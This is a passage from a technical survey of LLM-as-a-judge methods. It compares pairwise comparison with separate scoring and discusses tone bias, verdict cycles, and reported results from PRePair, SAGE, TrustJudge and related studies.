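On the adversarial pairs, comparing two answers did worse than scoring each one separately with every judge, by 16 points for GPT-3.5 but only 2 for GPT-4o. On MT-Bench, comparing did better by 5 to 17 points. Ties exaggerate the MT-Bench advantage, because the scores were whole numbers and often equal. In the original MT-Bench study, GPT-4's scores agreed with first-turn human votes 6 points less often than its comparisons did, but the difference disappeared once Zheng and colleagues left out ties. Comparing still has an advantage on ordinary pairs. It did better by 4 to 12 points on 358 chat pairs from RewardBench, where Jeong and colleagues avoided most ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

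Comparing two answers can lead a judge to overlook a flaw that it identifies when evaluating one alone. In one case, the instruction was to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer listed uses from self-driving cars to fraud detection, and the other described a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. When GPT-3.5 compared them, it listed breadth as a strength of the first answer and lack of depth as a weakness of the second. When it evaluated the first answer alone, it identified a different problem, which was that the instruction called for a single example.

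The judge often identifies a flaw in a candidate and chooses that candidate anyway. Two of the researchers read 100 explanations that had led to wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described what was wrong with the chosen candidate. The prompt had asked for the strengths and weaknesses of both candidates, so the judge had to find some fault with each, and it erred in how heavily it weighed the fault.

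PRePair is meant to keep each candidate from influencing the judge's analysis of the other. The judge analyses each candidate in a separate prompt, then receives both candidates with both analyses and gives a verdict. Jeong and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 24.48% over plain comparison across six judges on LLMBar, which is an average accuracy gain of 11 percentage points. The gain may be nearer 9 points, because the paper gives two different baselines for Llama-3.1-8B, 48.6% and 61.4%.

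Writing the analyses in separate prompts helped GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4o. In a control where the judge wrote the same two analyses with both candidates in view, GPT-3.5 scored 37.6%, compared with 54.2% for PRePair, while GPT-4o scored 86.2% either way. PRePair lowered the accuracy of GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini on MT-Bench by about 3 points, and on LLMBar it did not beat plain scoring with GPT-4 or GPT-4o. PRePair needs an extra call for each candidate, but a developer can reuse the analyses, so making all 15 comparisons among six responses takes only six analyses.

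In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of tone on four judges from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They took the losing response in each MT-Bench pair and had a model make it more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its facts. The rewritten response then won 35% of the time when the judges compared the two responses directly, and 9% when they scored each one separately. The test included no neutral rewrite, so any rewording might have caused some of these reversals. For open-ended questions, tone can also be a fair reason to prefer one response.

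Their second test removes that doubt by judging responses only on formatting rules that a program can check. When both candidates followed every rule, the judges gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them separately, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of side-by-side comparisons. A judge that gave every response the same score would also do well on these cases. But when one candidate broke a rule and had an assertive tone, scoring stayed accurate while comparison became much less accurate.

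### When verdicts form a cycle

Suppose a judge prefers whichever response is better on at least two of three qualities, and three responses rank as follows.

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | X | Y | Z |
| Clarity | Y | Z | X |
| Detail | Z | X | Y |

Suppose a judge compares two answers on accuracy, detail and clarity, and picks the one that is better on at least two of the three. It could prefer X to Y on accuracy and detail, Y to Z on accuracy and clarity, and Z to X on clarity and detail. The judge has applied the same rule each time, yet no ranking of the three answers is consistent with all its verdicts. Giving each answer a single fixed score cannot produce such a cycle, because no three numbers satisfy x > y > z > x.

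A judge may prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If all three pairs are compared, each response has one win and one loss, so a Bradley-Terry model rates them as equal. In a knockout tournament, the winner depends on which pair is compared first. Z wins if the first pair is X and Y, and X wins if it is Y and Z. Comparing each response only with a baseline hides the cycle. If the baseline is Y, X ranks above Z, although the judge prefers Z to X.

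AlpacaEval compares every model with a single baseline. Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). They averaged each judge's probabilities over both answer orders and looked for contradictions among three models' responses to the same instruction, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself on 4.0% of instructions when the models differed clearly in strength and on 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23%, whichever models were compared. Choosing at random in all three comparisons would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

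Position bias explains part of this, but GPT-4-Turbo formed cycles even on instructions where swapping the answers' order changed none of its three preferences. Adding a checklist of criteria to the prompt slightly reduced the contradictions. Chain of thought and a tie option both increased them, even though chain of thought reduced position bias.

The team then ranked 20 models 20 times, using each model once as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. This is a strict test, because a single swap between two neighbouring models makes both fail. The models' overall win rates contained no cycles, so most contradictions on single instructions cancel out in the totals.

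Comparing all 20 models with each other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results removes the dependence on a baseline. With length control, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964, a small gain for 190 pairings instead of 19. Another version needs about five pairings to place a new model among 20, choosing each opponent based on the model's results so far, as in a Swiss chess tournament.

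Measured rates of cycles vary widely. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tested long answers to questions, found cycles in 4.7% of GPT-4o's testable cases, 12.2% of Llama-4's and 15.3% of Gemini-2.5's. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four judges compared the coherence of eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples of summaries formed cycles, but 33% to 50% of articles had at least one.

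A judge's verdicts form a cycle when it prefers summary A to B, B to C and C to A. Each article's eight summaries form 56 triples, so Llama-3.1-70B's cycle rate of 0.8% means an average of 0.45 cycles per article. If these were scattered at random, they would affect about 36% of articles, close to the 33% observed. Gupta and Kumar conclude that low average rates hide widespread inconsistency, but for this judge the share of affected articles is about what the average rate implies. Mistral-Small's cycles were more concentrated, with 17 of the 56 triples forming cycles on its worst article. Removing all cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible did not reliably bring the rankings closer to human ones. Compared with ranking by win rate, it improved the result for one judge, worsened it for another and left two unchanged.

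The rule for ties also affects how many cycles a study finds. *Pair Difficulty Matters* counts a verdict as a tie if it flips when the order of the two texts is swapped, and it found no cycles for any of its six judges, including GPT-5.4-mini. Contradictions appeared instead as two ties and a win, where A ties with B and B ties with C, but one of A and C beats the other. For five of the judges, this happened in 4% to 14% of triples. Some of these results are reasonable, since two differences too small to detect can add up to one large enough to detect.

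The same study argues that such contradictions do little harm to a ranking. In a Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-probability of the data by the gap in strength between the two texts. If the gap is 0.1, the two outcomes have probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, so a reversal is very weak evidence, whereas a gap of 3 gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and makes a reversal strong evidence.

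Gemma-3-4B, for example, was consistent on only 22% of pairs of school texts, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet their rankings correlated almost equally with the teachers' ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on pairs far apart in quality predicted ranking accuracy well (0.90), but consistency on close pairs did not (0.25). These results are less reassuring for a leaderboard of closely matched chatbots, or for picking the best of several responses from one model, because most of the pairs there are close.

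### Contradictions across a whole set

Feng and colleagues use two further measures in SAGE. The first is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 of a judge's verdicts on a question (15 pairs, each in both orders) to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. The second compares the judge's choices with its scores. The judge scores each answer twice, and a pair counts as consistent if the answer with the higher average score also wins the comparison.

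| Judge | Changes needed, easier set | Changes needed, harder set | Scores match choices, easier set | Scores match choices, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.09 | 4.08 | 68.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 2.16 | 6.70 | 77.7% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.38 | 7.45 | 53.1% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.50 | 7.87 | 70.2% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.41 | 8.87 | 61.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 4.43 | 7.69 | 46.2% | 38.4% |

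*Average changes per question and share of matching pairs for six of 13 judges, from Feng and colleagues.*

The first measure mostly counts order flips again. Every flipped pair needs at least one change, and GPT-5-Chat flipped on 43.6% of the harder pairs, or about 6.5 of the 15 pairs per question. Flips therefore account for nearly all of its 6.70 changes per question. After subtracting the changes needed for flips, all 13 judges have less than one change per question left that could be due to cycles and other contradictions. Cycles may be more common than this remainder suggests, because correcting a flipped pair can also break a cycle.

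People did no better than many of the models. On a sample of the harder questions, graduate students' verdicts needed 6.52 changes, about 1.5 more than their flips explain. But different students judged the two orders, so this figure includes disagreement between people.

Ties probably explain much of the low match between scores and choices. If a judge's scores and choices were unrelated and it never called a tie, they would still match on half the pairs. DeepSeek-V3's 20.2% therefore suggests that it often gave both answers the same score, rather than choosing the one it had scored lower. GPT-4's results on MT-Bench support this reading. Its scores and comparisons agreed on 70% of first-turn votes with ties included and on 97% without them.

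TrustJudge, from Wang and colleagues, measures both problems as rates. Its conflict ratio is the share of pairs where the judge's scores don't match its choice, including pairs where the scores are equal but one response wins. Its non-transitivity ratio is the share of sets of four or five responses that contain at least one cycle or broken chain of ties.

| Judge | Conflict ratio | Sets of four with a contradiction | Sets of five with a contradiction |
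|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 32.4% → 8.1% | 54.7% → 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 20.3% → 3.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 7.2% → 1.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 11.7% → 2.8% | 24.3% → 6.0% |

*Rates with ordinary judging, then with TrustJudge's corrections, from Wang and colleagues.*

A set of five contains ten triples, so these rates are higher than rates per triple. The correction for comparisons adds the probabilities from both answer orders. The correction for scores prompts the judge for a number on a 100-point scale and averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

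Averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, reduces conflicts with its pairwise verdicts partly by separating responses that would otherwise tie. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. Taking the most likely score gives both a 4, which conflicts with any verdict except a tie. The averages are 4.4 and 3.6, which agree with a preference for the first response. The conflicts that remain after averaging are more serious because few of them can come from exact ties in the scores.

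### When to score and when to compare

The main argument for comparing answers is that scores are coarse and vary between judges. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, examined 480 chatbot responses scored by GPT-4.1-nano, using GPT-5's scores as the standard. GPT-4.1-nano gave 61.0% of them a score of exactly 0.85, and its scores correlated only 0.39 with GPT-5's. But when it gave two responses different scores, GPT-5 agreed 73.6% of the time about which was better. Sood concludes that such a judge is more useful for ordering responses than for measuring them.

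Sood's result confirms that separate scores fail on close pairs. Among 49 pairs of responses to the same prompt, the scores differed on 26 and put 22 pairs in the right order. In 18 of those 22, one response came from a model set up to be unhelpful. On the other eight pairs with different scores, the order was right only four times. Sood ran no pairwise prompts, so the result doesn't show that a direct comparison would do better.

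Comparison is the better choice when responses are open-ended, the differences between them are small but real, and the developer needs only their order. Choosing between two versions of a chatbot is a typical case. Scoring each response separately is better when the judge can check a requirement, such as a formatting rule, by reading one response, or when one response may have a more persuasive tone. Scoring is also necessary when a response must meet a fixed standard, because a comparison produces a winner even if both responses are dangerous.

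Scoring is also cheaper than pairwise comparison when there are many responses. A developer can score all of them and compare only those that tie at the top, but tone is most likely to decide the verdict when responses are this close. Analysing each response separately before comparing them, as PRePair does, might help with these close pairs, although Jeong and colleagues tested the method only on whole test sets.
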